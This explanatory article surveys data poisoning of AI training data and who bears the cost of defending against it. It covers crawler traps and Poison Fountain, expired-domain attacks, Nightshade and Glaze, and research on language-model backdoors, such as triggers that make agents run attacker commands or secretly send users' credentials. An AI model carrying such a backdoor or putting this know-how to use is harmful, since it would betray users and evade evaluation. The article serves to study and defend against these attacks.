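# The unequal burden of defending against data poisoning: large AI developers, open-source projects and academic users

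## What is data poisoning, and who has to defend against it?

Data poisoning means deliberately putting false or manipulated material into the data an AI model learns from, so that the model behaves worse or differently. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The problem now also affects language and image models, because their developers gather much of their training data from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Defence takes computing power, clean data and skilled people, and the organisations that build and adapt AI models have very different amounts of these resources.

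Suppose a university group wants a language model to answer questions about crop diseases. It cannot afford to build one from scratch, so it downloads a public model and trains it for a few days on several thousand questions and answers from its own field stations. When the group tests the result, some answers are vague and others confidently recommend the wrong treatment. The group's examples may contain mistakes, its training settings may be bad, or the public model may never have learned much about crops. Somebody may also have planted false farming advice on web pages that the model's original developer collected. Any of these would produce the same bad answers, and the group has little that would help it tell them apart. It doesn't have the text the public model was trained on, or a second model trained without the suspect text for comparison.

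### How the group's model came about

The model went through two rounds of training. In the first, pretraining, its developer trained it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, most of it from the internet. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) would need about 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to make the best use of the computing power. The group did only the second round, fine-tuning, which is smaller and adapts the model to a purpose, typically with a modest set of carefully prepared examples.

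Engineers also call the parameters weights, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, uses the term regardless of the licence or what else the developer discloses. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Only a fully open model would let the group look for false crop advice in the pretraining text. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

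Filtering takes place between collection and pretraining. It removes documents or images from a dataset using rules, trained classifiers or a language model that reviews them. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order for web text. Software extracts the main text from each page, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality and finally removes near-duplicates. Some projects add a classifier that scores each document. Zhang and colleagues point out that these steps treat a document's surface quality as a sign of the quality of its content. An attacker can exploit this by writing fluently.

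### Degraded models, backdoors and honest mistakes

A degraded model performs worse in general or on some subject, and anyone who asks the right question can encounter the fault. NIST calls general degradation "availability poisoning", because enough of it makes a model useless. It uses "targeted poisoning" for damage limited to a few chosen inputs. Planted advice about one crop disease would be closer to targeted poisoning.

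A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a question or a small patch in an image. Without the trigger, the model performs normally. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists the measures that researchers use to rate an attack. An effective backdoor scores high on two of them: attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended) and clean performance (how closely the poisoned model matches an unpoisoned one on all other inputs).

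According to NIST, standard accuracy measures usually reveal availability poisoning because the drop is large. But a developer has to know what score to expect, and the university group has a new task and no earlier result to compare against. A backdoor may cause no visible drop at all, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that typical evaluations can miss one for this reason. A backdoor is therefore an unlikely explanation for the group's poor answers, though the model could still contain one. The paper also reports that the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the model.

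Fendley and colleagues also observe that researchers use the word "poisoning" loosely. In data poisoning proper, the attacker supplies tainted data and the victim does the training, whereas in model poisoning the attacker controls the training and hands over a model with the fault already inside. A dataset maintainer can act against tainted data but not against a rigged training run. The distinction hardly matters for the group, since either fault would arrive inside the same downloaded weights. NIST warns that some backdoors persist even after downstream users fine-tune the model.

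Bad data can also enter a training set by accident. Software that digitised two scientific papers from the 1950s read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later, the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" turned up in papers from Iran, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found commercial language models repeating the phrase and identified Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the most likely route into their training data.

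Poison differs from an error of this kind because it is intentional, but intent is seldom visible in the text itself. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, offers a rule of thumb for models in operation. A slow decline in performance suggests data drift, meaning that the world has changed since the training data was collected, while an abrupt change more likely points to an attacker. The rule suits an operator who watches one model for months, but a group that has just downloaded a model has no trend to inspect. Cleaning up errors and defending against poison therefore overlap a good deal in practice. Poison is harder to defend against, though, because an attacker can rewrite the text to get past a rule written to catch it, while a scanning error does not adapt.

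### From a web page to a user

Suppose the false advice began as one article on a gardening site. Whoever controls the site can edit or delete the article but not the copies that others make, and may never learn which models trained on those copies.

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, makes the first copy. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) announced an archive of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected in two weeks. A crawl's operators can choose which sites to visit, but nobody could read everything it collects. The NSA considers web-crawled data riskier than other large collections because it has no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no approved original to check pages against.

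Next, the maintainer of a public dataset filters the crawl. The maintainer has the article as a separate document, with its web address, and so can delete it more easily than most others in the chain. But the maintainer has to find it first, and Zhang and colleagues report that output from tools built to obstruct AI crawlers has already passed through Common Crawl into FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. The maintainer can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, so that anyone who downloads the dataset can confirm that nothing changed on the way. The hash will still match if the false article was in the dataset when the maintainer computed it, so a match does not show that the data is true. After release, the maintainer can correct the next version but cannot recall the copies already in use.

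Before pretraining, the developer of the base model (the general-purpose model on which others build) can search the dataset, filter it again and decide how to mix it with other sources. After pretraining, deleting a poisoned article from the dataset doesn't remove it from the model, because any influence it had is spread over billions of parameters, together with the influence of all the other training data.

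The developer then uploads the weights to a model-sharing site, which can inspect, label and remove files. Hugging Face (2026) reported that in 2025 it had 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and more than 500,000 public datasets. Its documentation page *Malware Scanning* says that a scanner checks every file each time somebody changes a repository, and that the site warns users about unsafe files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* covers a file format that can run hidden code when loaded, and recommends using models from people and organisations the user trusts. These scans look for malicious code, so they can't detect false crop advice encoded in a model's weights. NIST also says that scanning model files helps with some risks in the AI supply chain, but that detecting a poisoned model requires new approaches.

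The university group can change any of the weights it downloaded and read all of its own examples. It can see the pretraining text only if the model is fully open, not just open-weight. It could then search that text for the article, but Snoswell and colleagues note that most researchers outside large technology companies lack the computing resources to work at the scale of Common Crawl.

Many others are in the same position. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, told Fortune (2026) that its models have more than 300,000 derivatives. A fault in a popular base model can therefore spread widely, though not every derivative inherits every flaw, since fine-tuning changes a model and may weaken the flaw. The farmer who asks the group's adapted model a question sees only the answer, and can doubt it, complain or stop asking.

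### Who carries the work

Five kinds of actor matter most when comparing the burden of defence. A large developer is a company that trains leading models and has its own data collection, security staff and large computing budget. It may handle most of the process itself, from crawling the web to running the chat interface. A small developer is a university group, non-profit, start-up or volunteer project that trains or adapts models on a limited budget. Dataset maintainers compile and publish data collections, and model-sharing sites distribute models and datasets. A downstream user is anyone who uses or adapts a model or dataset that someone else made. One organisation can have several of these roles. A university group that adapts a base model is a downstream user of that model and the developer of the adapted one. A large developer that trains on a public dataset is also a downstream user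 of that dataset.

The NSA's guidance assigns duties to nearly all of them. Curators should attach hashes to their data, recheck their sources periodically and certify the dataset when they publish it. Developers of base models should filter out malicious material and give assurances that their data contained nothing known to be compromised. Those who use other people's data or models should verify the hashes and strongly consider demanding formal certification. Each duty is sensible, but the university group has no way to make anyone issue the certificate it asks for.

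If an organisation lacks the resources to check web-crawled data properly, the NSA recommends not using it until some trust infrastructure exists. The NSA wrote this advice mainly for government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, for whom abstaining may well be reasonable. To follow it, a research group working in a language with little curated text might have to give up its project. Model-sharing sites also leave much of the defence to users. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), which studies unsafe model files rather than poisoned training data, cites earlier research that found platforms' safeguards often gave only partial protection and frequently shifted responsibility to users.

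### Three costs, and three meanings of "unequal"

Defenders try to keep poisoned data out, detect any that gets through and repair the damage. They keep it out by checking sources, verifying downloads and filtering data, mostly before training starts. They detect it by testing the finished model, which requires people who know what to look for and, ideally, a reference model trained the same way without the poisoned data. To repair the damage, they can remove the poisoned documents and retrain the model, or alter it directly, and then correct whatever people have built on it in the meantime.

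In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort technical defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Defences applied after training generally need full access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. A university group that downloads an open-weight model gets the access but not the clean data. A customer who can use a closed model only through a company's online service gets neither and has to rely on the company.

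When a dataset maintainer saves money by skipping a check, the people who train models on the data often have to pay for repairs. A group that downloads a well-filtered dataset, however, benefits from the maintainer's work for free, so small projects do not necessarily carry the heavier load.

Whether the burden is unequal also depends on how it is measured. One measure is cost relative to budget. If a round of filtering costs $20,000, that is a fifth of a $100,000 research budget but 0.02% of a $100 million training budget. Another measure is the loss when defence fails. A large developer may suffer the larger loss in absolute terms, because a backdoor in a model with hundreds of millions of users can do far more harm than one in a crop-disease assistant. For the university group, though, losing a year's work may end the project. A third measure is whether a defender can act at all, which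 depends on access to the data and the weights as much as on money.

These measures can conflict. A large developer may spend the most and stand to lose the most, yet still be the best able to protect itself. A dataset maintainer can act early and cheaply on behalf of thousands of others, but may lose little if poisoned data gets through. The farmer spends nothing on defence because there is no defence to buy, so a comparison of security budgets would put the farmer's burden at zero.

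## How does poisoned material reach open and academic projects?

A small developer usually trains on a dataset that somebody else collected or adapts a model that somebody else built, and either may already be poisoned. The evidence is better for datasets, because researchers have followed planted text from websites into a public web archive and, in one case, on into a public pretraining dataset. For models, they have shown that an attacker could plant a fault with few resources, but not how often anybody does it. Some of the planted material comes from people protesting against AI companies, and it may hurt others more than it hurts the companies.

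### Poisoned text in shared datasets

Zhang and colleagues studied three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code containing deliberate mistakes. Participating sites forward crawlers to the service, where they collect this material. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler traps, often called tarpits, whose generated pages link to more generated pages. Nepenthes strings words together according to how often they follow one another in real writing, so its text sounds plausible for half a sentence but is meaningless. Iocaine's pages contain little besides titles, stray words and links.

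The traps exist mainly to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine and, for comparison, into an ordinary site with the same number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests. Such a visit ends only when the crawler reaches a limit its operator has set.

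The people behind Poison Fountain want to damage the models themselves. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported the launch in January 2026 and quoted the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source inside the project told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore doubted that enough site owners would take part, and thought AI companies might easily filter out the poisoned material.

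To find out where the output goes, Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, since companies don't publish what their commercial crawlers collect. They began with web addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving generated material. Eight qualified, and the archives for January to June 2026 contained generated material from three of them. Common Crawl had captured this material 704 times, and removing duplicates left 564 documents. The Nepenthes developer's maze supplied 495 of these, a blogger's home-made trap 55 and the Poison Fountain service 14.

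All three sites belong to people who build such tools. The one independent site in the sample that had installed Poison Fountain does not appear in the archive, so the study doesn't show that ordinary site owners are getting poison into Common Crawl. The figure of 564 also doesn't include 4,353 distinct documents that Common Crawl stored from two sites belonging to Iocaine's developer. The researchers left these out because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites.

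Either number is tiny compared with an archive that gains about two billion pages in a single crawl. A few thousand pages of nonsense are unlikely to lower a model's general quality. They would be more worrying if they carried a backdoor, because planting one takes few documents even in a large model. But Zhang and colleagues describe errors and gibberish in the tools' output, with no trigger.

The researchers then checked whether any of the material had reached FineWeb, a training dataset that draws on Common Crawl's archives up to June 2025. By then the archives held 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze. The researchers scanned the parts of FineWeb that came from two crawls, more than 443 million documents. Those crawls had captured 36 of the 53 pages, and one of the 36 was in FineWeb. It placed the Red Sox, a baseball team, "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language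 filter had scored the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Finding one page was about what the researchers expected, since 3.0% of archived maze pages survived when they ran FineWeb's filters themselves.

### What the public filters let through

Poison Fountain's output is harder to recognise than a trap's. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 documents by hand. They looked for false facts, broken logic, software functions that don't exist and real functions used incorrectly. They found at least one such defect in 68.0% of the sample (66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text) and nothing wrong in the rest. One fluent news report described a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

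The three researchers agreed closely, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Six language models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts. A stronger model might do better, at a higher price per document.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the material through four filtering pipelines whose recipes are public. StarCoder2, which handles code, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the Poison Fountain documents it kept, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The three pipelines for text gave more varied results.

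| Share of documents kept | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages (two versions) | 5.6% and 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb and DCLM-baseline removed genuine technical documentation at least as thoroughly as Poison Fountain text, so the low figures for that text don't show that they can detect poison. Most Poison Fountain text is written in the style of technical documentation, and the pipelines rejected it for its format, not its errors. A project that relaxed its rules to keep genuine software manuals would therefore risk letting in more of the poison as well. The blogger's home-made trap provides further evidence that the filters don't detect poison. Its text is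 also machine-generated, yet 69.1% of its archived pages passed FineWeb's filters and 63.6% passed C4's.

The same weakness appeared when Zhang and colleagues tested poisoned documents from three published attacks that had changed the behaviour of real models. They paired each document with its clean original, and the survival rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

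The study has two limits that matter for comparing large and small developers. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so their work does not show whether it would do any damage. They also did not test any company's private filters, which may be better or may have the same fault. Open projects look more exposed in this study partly because outsiders can test their published methods. The result for code also assumes that somebody has uploaded the faulty code to public repositories, because StarCoder2 takes its data from those and not from web crawls.

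### Expired domains and image datasets

Researchers had found a cheap way to poison public image datasets several years earlier. Many of these datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because the images would fill hundreds of terabytes and copyright or privacy rules may prevent maintainers from distributing copies. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then, some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy a lapsed domain and decide what appears at the old addresses.

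In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public collections, by buying lapsed domains for $60. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, and earlier research had found that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset was often enough for an attack. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in any one of the ten datasets they examined. Older datasets were the most exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. A research group that downloads an old collection today therefore runs a greater risk than one that saved a copy when the collection was new, whatever their budgets.

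These prices date from 2022 and 2023. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted hash-based integrity checks.

### Altered model weights

A group that avoids suspect data can still download a poisoned model. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tampered with an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, using only ten poisoned training examples, according to Digital Trends. The altered model reliably wrote code with a security hole that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models turned out to be easier to corrupt than smaller ones. A French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, adds that a backdoor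 of this kind can steal confidential data and stay inactive until specific conditions arise.

Paxton-Fear's result concerns the cost of making a poisoned model. To harm anyone, an attacker would also have to publish the model and persuade people to download it. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin's blog post in reply, is based on this point. An altered model is a new file with a new hash, so people who keep using the original release are unaffected. Digital signatures, and rules about who may publish under an organisation's name, already deal with impostors. The post argues that customers of online AI services are worse off, because the provider can replace the model without telling them.

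A university group can guard against tampered copies of a base model by downloading it from the developer's own page and checking the hash. This is less useful to a group that wants a version somebody else has adapted, for instance to a particular language, because a matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by the uploader. A large developer that trains its own base model seldom needs to take this risk.

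The consequences may also be growing. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. This can lead to malicious code running on a user's machine. A programmer may notice dangerous code suggested by a chatbot before running it, but an agent may run it straight away.

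### What Nightshade and Glaze do to images

Artists were poisoning images well before Poison Fountain appeared. The two best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, come from a University of Chicago group that includes the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. Both make small changes to a picture that people barely notice but that affect how an image model represents it.

Glaze, a free program available since March 2023, protects an artist's style from imitation. Someone can imitate an illustrator by fine-tuning an image model on 10 to 20 of the illustrator's pictures. If the illustrator has treated those pictures with Glaze, the model learns a different style from the one people see. The method assumes that most of the pictures have been treated. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that an imitator could still use older pictures the artist had posted online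 unprotected.

Nightshade is designed to poison the base model, which would affect everyone who uses it. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tool can alter a picture of a dog so that a model in training reads it as a cat, although people still see a dog and the caption is unchanged. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws cats when users ask for dogs. The damage also spreads to related words such as "puppy" and "husky".

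An attacker needs few images because even a huge dataset contains relatively few images of most concepts. Shan and colleagues examined LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned images, and found that over 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images. On average, an attack succeeded when the number of poisoned images equalled 2% of the number of clean images of the same or related concepts. For a concept with 100,000 related clean images, an attacker would need about 2,000 poisoned ones.

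In their best-known result, Shan and colleagues used fewer than 100 poisoned images to corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest model in a popular open-weight series, generated for a single concept. When they attacked 250 concepts with 100 images each, the whole model deteriorated until it scored worse than an image generator from 2017. But they continued training the finished model on 50,000 clean images plus the poison, rather than training it from scratch. The 250 attacks would come to 25,000 poisoned images, half as many as the clean ones.

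A small developer updating a public model on a modest collection is closer to this set-up than a company training on billions of images. According to TheBlaze's *Data poisoning tool allows artists to corrupt AI models*, Zhao said it would be difficult to do real damage to models trained on billions of samples.

### Raising the price of unlicensed images

Shan and colleagues say they released a tool that can damage models because companies can ignore artists' requests not to train on their work. Artists can make these requests through an opt-out list or robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid, but they have no reliable way to discover violations. Large companies have promised to respect robots.txt, according to the paper, while smaller AI companies "have no incentive to do so".

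Nightshade is meant to give developers an incentive to license images. Boing Boing's *Nightshade a new tool artists can use to poison AI models* (2024) quotes the team as saying that its goal "is not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed images more expensive, so that licensing becomes a realistic alternative. In University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*, Zhao spoke of giving "a little bit of teeth to copyright". A developer can pay for a licence, or take the images without permission and then bear the cost of cleaning them and the risk of a damaged model. Artists can't force the developer to choose the licence, but if enough of them poison their work, taking it may become more expensive than licensing it.

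Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and by June 2025 Nightshade and Glaze together had more than 8.8 million, according to *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025). Scientific American interviewed an artist, Zakuga, who runs every piece of her work through Nightshade and then Glaze. Download counts don't measure how many treated images have ended up in training datasets.

The leverage argument works best against a company that can afford to license images. If poison makes free images too risky, the company can buy licences. A volunteer project or university group may be unable to pay for millions of licences at any plausible price, and may have to give up training image models. Artists who object to any unlicensed use might accept that outcome, but it would not bring them licence fees.

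### How well the protection holds

The leverage also depends on poisoned images being hard to remove, and early tests suggested they were. Shan and colleagues tried several ways of detecting Nightshade images. Two methods, which screened images by training loss or by how well the picture matched its caption, caught fewer than half of the poisoned images, and removing the ones they caught reduced the attack's success by less than five percentage points. According to the University of Chicago's Glaze website, screenshots, cropping, compression and added noise do not break Glaze's protection.

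Later work was much less favourable to Glaze. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that imitators could get around it with simple preprocessing, such as enlarging the pictures with an off-the-shelf image model. After the user study for that paper was finished, the Glaze team released version 2.0, promising greater robustness. Hönig and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on one cartoon artist's work and found that the new version altered the pictures more visibly but protected them no better. One artist is a small sample, and the Glaze team has since responded with version 2.1, which it claimed was more resistant to this sort of attack (*GLEAN*, 2024).

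An update can protect only the pictures that an artist treats with it. The artist cannot strengthen copies that somebody has already downloaded with the old protection. The *Glaze* paper had warned that such a tool might not be future-proof.

The most serious challenge to Nightshade is LightShed, a tool from researchers in Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. It also works on Glaze. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed checks whether an image has been altered, learns the pattern of the alteration from public examples, and then removes it. Because Nightshade and Glaze are free to download, the researchers could make as many treated images as they needed to train it.

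Shan and colleagues anticipated that somebody might learn to detect Nightshade, and did not regard this as failure. A developer who detects and discards a treated picture no longer trains on it, which is what the artist wanted. But LightShed both detects the protection and removes it, so a developer can train on the picture anyway. In TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers, presents the result as an opportunity to develop stronger protection together and offers to help artists do so.

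LightShed weakens artists' leverage over anyone who uses it. University researchers built it, which is evidence that large companies are not the only ones able to defend against Nightshade. Small developers still have to know about such a tool and run it on every image before training, which a company with its own data team is more likely to do routinely.

### The dispute over collateral damage

Critics say the protest tools harm the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns in its headline of "a huge risk of collateral damage". For open projects, the argument is that poison on a public web page reaches whoever collects that page, and that large developers can spend heavily on private filters and buy licensed data, whereas open projects rely on public archives and filters. A campaign against ChatGPT might therefore do more harm to a university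 model than to ChatGPT.

Zhang and colleagues found output from poisoning tools in Common Crawl and FineWeb, which anyone can use. Their findings also weaken the argument that poison affects only crawlers that ignore a site's instructions. The Nepenthes site's robots.txt file excludes its download folders but leaves the maze open to crawlers by default. When a crawler requests robots.txt from Poison Fountain, the service returns more generated text, so even a crawler that obeys robots.txt gets no instruction to stay away.

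Small users are the intended target of Glaze. Shan and colleagues write that it is meant to stop home users from fine-tuning local copies of models, which people can do only with models they can download. An imitator with an open-weight model and a home computer may be a more immediate threat to an illustrator than a large company is.

Defenders of the tools have two main replies. One is that open projects also use people's work without consent. LAION-5B lists about five billion images from the web, and its maintainers did not need the artists' permission to list them. In the same interview, Zhao objects to the idea that "whatever you put online is anyone else's training fodder", an objection that applies to universities as much as to corporations. If the artist objects to the lack of consent, the trainer's budget makes no difference, but the case for poisoning a non-profit research model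 is much weaker if the objection is to a rich company profiting from unpaid work.

The other reply is that site owners pay for the bandwidth and server time that crawlers use, even when the crawler belongs to a non-profit. Owners may see a trap as a way to shift some of that expense back to the crawler's operator. But a shared archive reduces the number of visits, and Carlini and colleagues note that public snapshots discourage researchers from scraping the same sites again. If poison made Common Crawl unreliable, groups with enough money might run their own crawlers and site owners could get more traffic, while other groups would have to make do with the poisoned archive.

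Site owners can also block crawlers. Zhang and colleagues cite figures showing that more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, over 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, a public text dataset, became fully off limits. Blocking also deprives open projects of data, but a dataset maintainer can see that a site is missing and look for a substitute. A false page that passes the filters is harder to notice because it looks like any other page.

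The harm from poison is much harder to establish. No open-model project appears to have reported publicly that a protest tool damaged one of its models. Shan and colleagues measured damage in models they had poisoned themselves, and Zhang and colleagues did not train any. Reddit discussions of these tools don't provide evidence of harm either. In communities that support AI, Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts criticising image protection, poisoning or crawler traps. Six questioned whether the tools work, and none opposed their use in principle.

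Reports of successful poisoning can also describe attacks that don't affect training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a coordinated group got the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false claim from a page it has just retrieved, without any change to the underlying model. The user is still misled, but the search company can correct the answer by dropping the page, without retraining the model.

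A direct test would be to train the same open model twice, once with the tools' output and once without. At the quantities found so far, a few thousand pages among billions, the difference might be too small to measure. Open projects would learn more from testing a small model fine-tuned on a few thousand scraped documents, because a handful of bad pages could make up a noticeable share of the fine-tuning data.

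## Does a larger model or training budget give protection?

A large developer trains on far more clean text than a small one, which seems to reduce the harm from the same amount of some kinds of poison. For example, a big enough model, trained for long enough, can tolerate a great deal of meaningless text. In experiments, however, extra clean text has given little protection against backdoors, and larger models have often been easier to corrupt with them than smaller ones.

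### How many documents a backdoor takes

Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, a larger training set gives protection because the attacker must supply more poisoned documents. If each contains 1,680 tokens, the attacker needs about 7,000 documents to make up 0.1% of a 12-billion-token corpus and about 155,000 for a 260-billion-token corpus.

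*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a test of whether the attacker's task grows in this way. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured its effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

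One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents again determined the outcome.

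The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share that is of the data for two of these models and of two much larger collections, whose sizes appear in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026).

| Training data | Size in tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.0035% (one token in 29,000) |
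| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00016% (one in 619,000) |
| DCLM-Baseline, a filtered public dataset | 3.8 trillion | 0.000011% (one in 9 million) |
| DCLM-Pool, the unfiltered web text behind it | 240 trillion | 0.0000002% (one in 570 million) |

The last two rows are only calculations, since the experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens. If an attack still needs about 250 poisoned documents beyond that point, a larger crawl makes the attacker's job easier because it includes more pages where someone could plant them.

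The same researchers found a similar result when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A university group that collected a hundred times more clean examples would therefore have gained almost no protection against this backdoor.

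The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately. Their backdoor made an agent secretly send the user's login credentials elsewhere while it did its normal work. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the dataset, but it commonly did from about 1,000. More clean data didn't prevent the backdoor and helped to hide it. Models that had seen more poisoned than clean examples often misbehaved without the trigger as well, which makes them easier to catch.

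### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This stage, called post-training, might remove a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* states that the researchers had not tested whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a small simulation with the language-switching backdoor, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the success rate in a 6.9-billion-parameter model to almost zero. But those examples taught the model to answer in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know what the backdoor did would not know which examples to write.

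A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a pretraining backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agents could still run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

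All three models were trained on the same poisoned and clean documents, so the difference comes from model size. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents, though. Hu and colleagues put 0.1% of the corpus at about 500,000 documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the less effective trigger on the largest model, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, although they ran this test only once. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured right after pretraining. An attacker who wants a more complex behaviour to survive post-training may need many times more documents, and nobody has established how that number changes with corpus size.

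In one experiment, clean post-training removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, with no trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with the same share of poisoned data at each size. After pretraining, the shift in preference was about equal across sizes. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in models of overlapping sizes, so the difference probably has more to do with the type of poison or the post-training than with size.

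### Larger models and poisoned fine-tuning data

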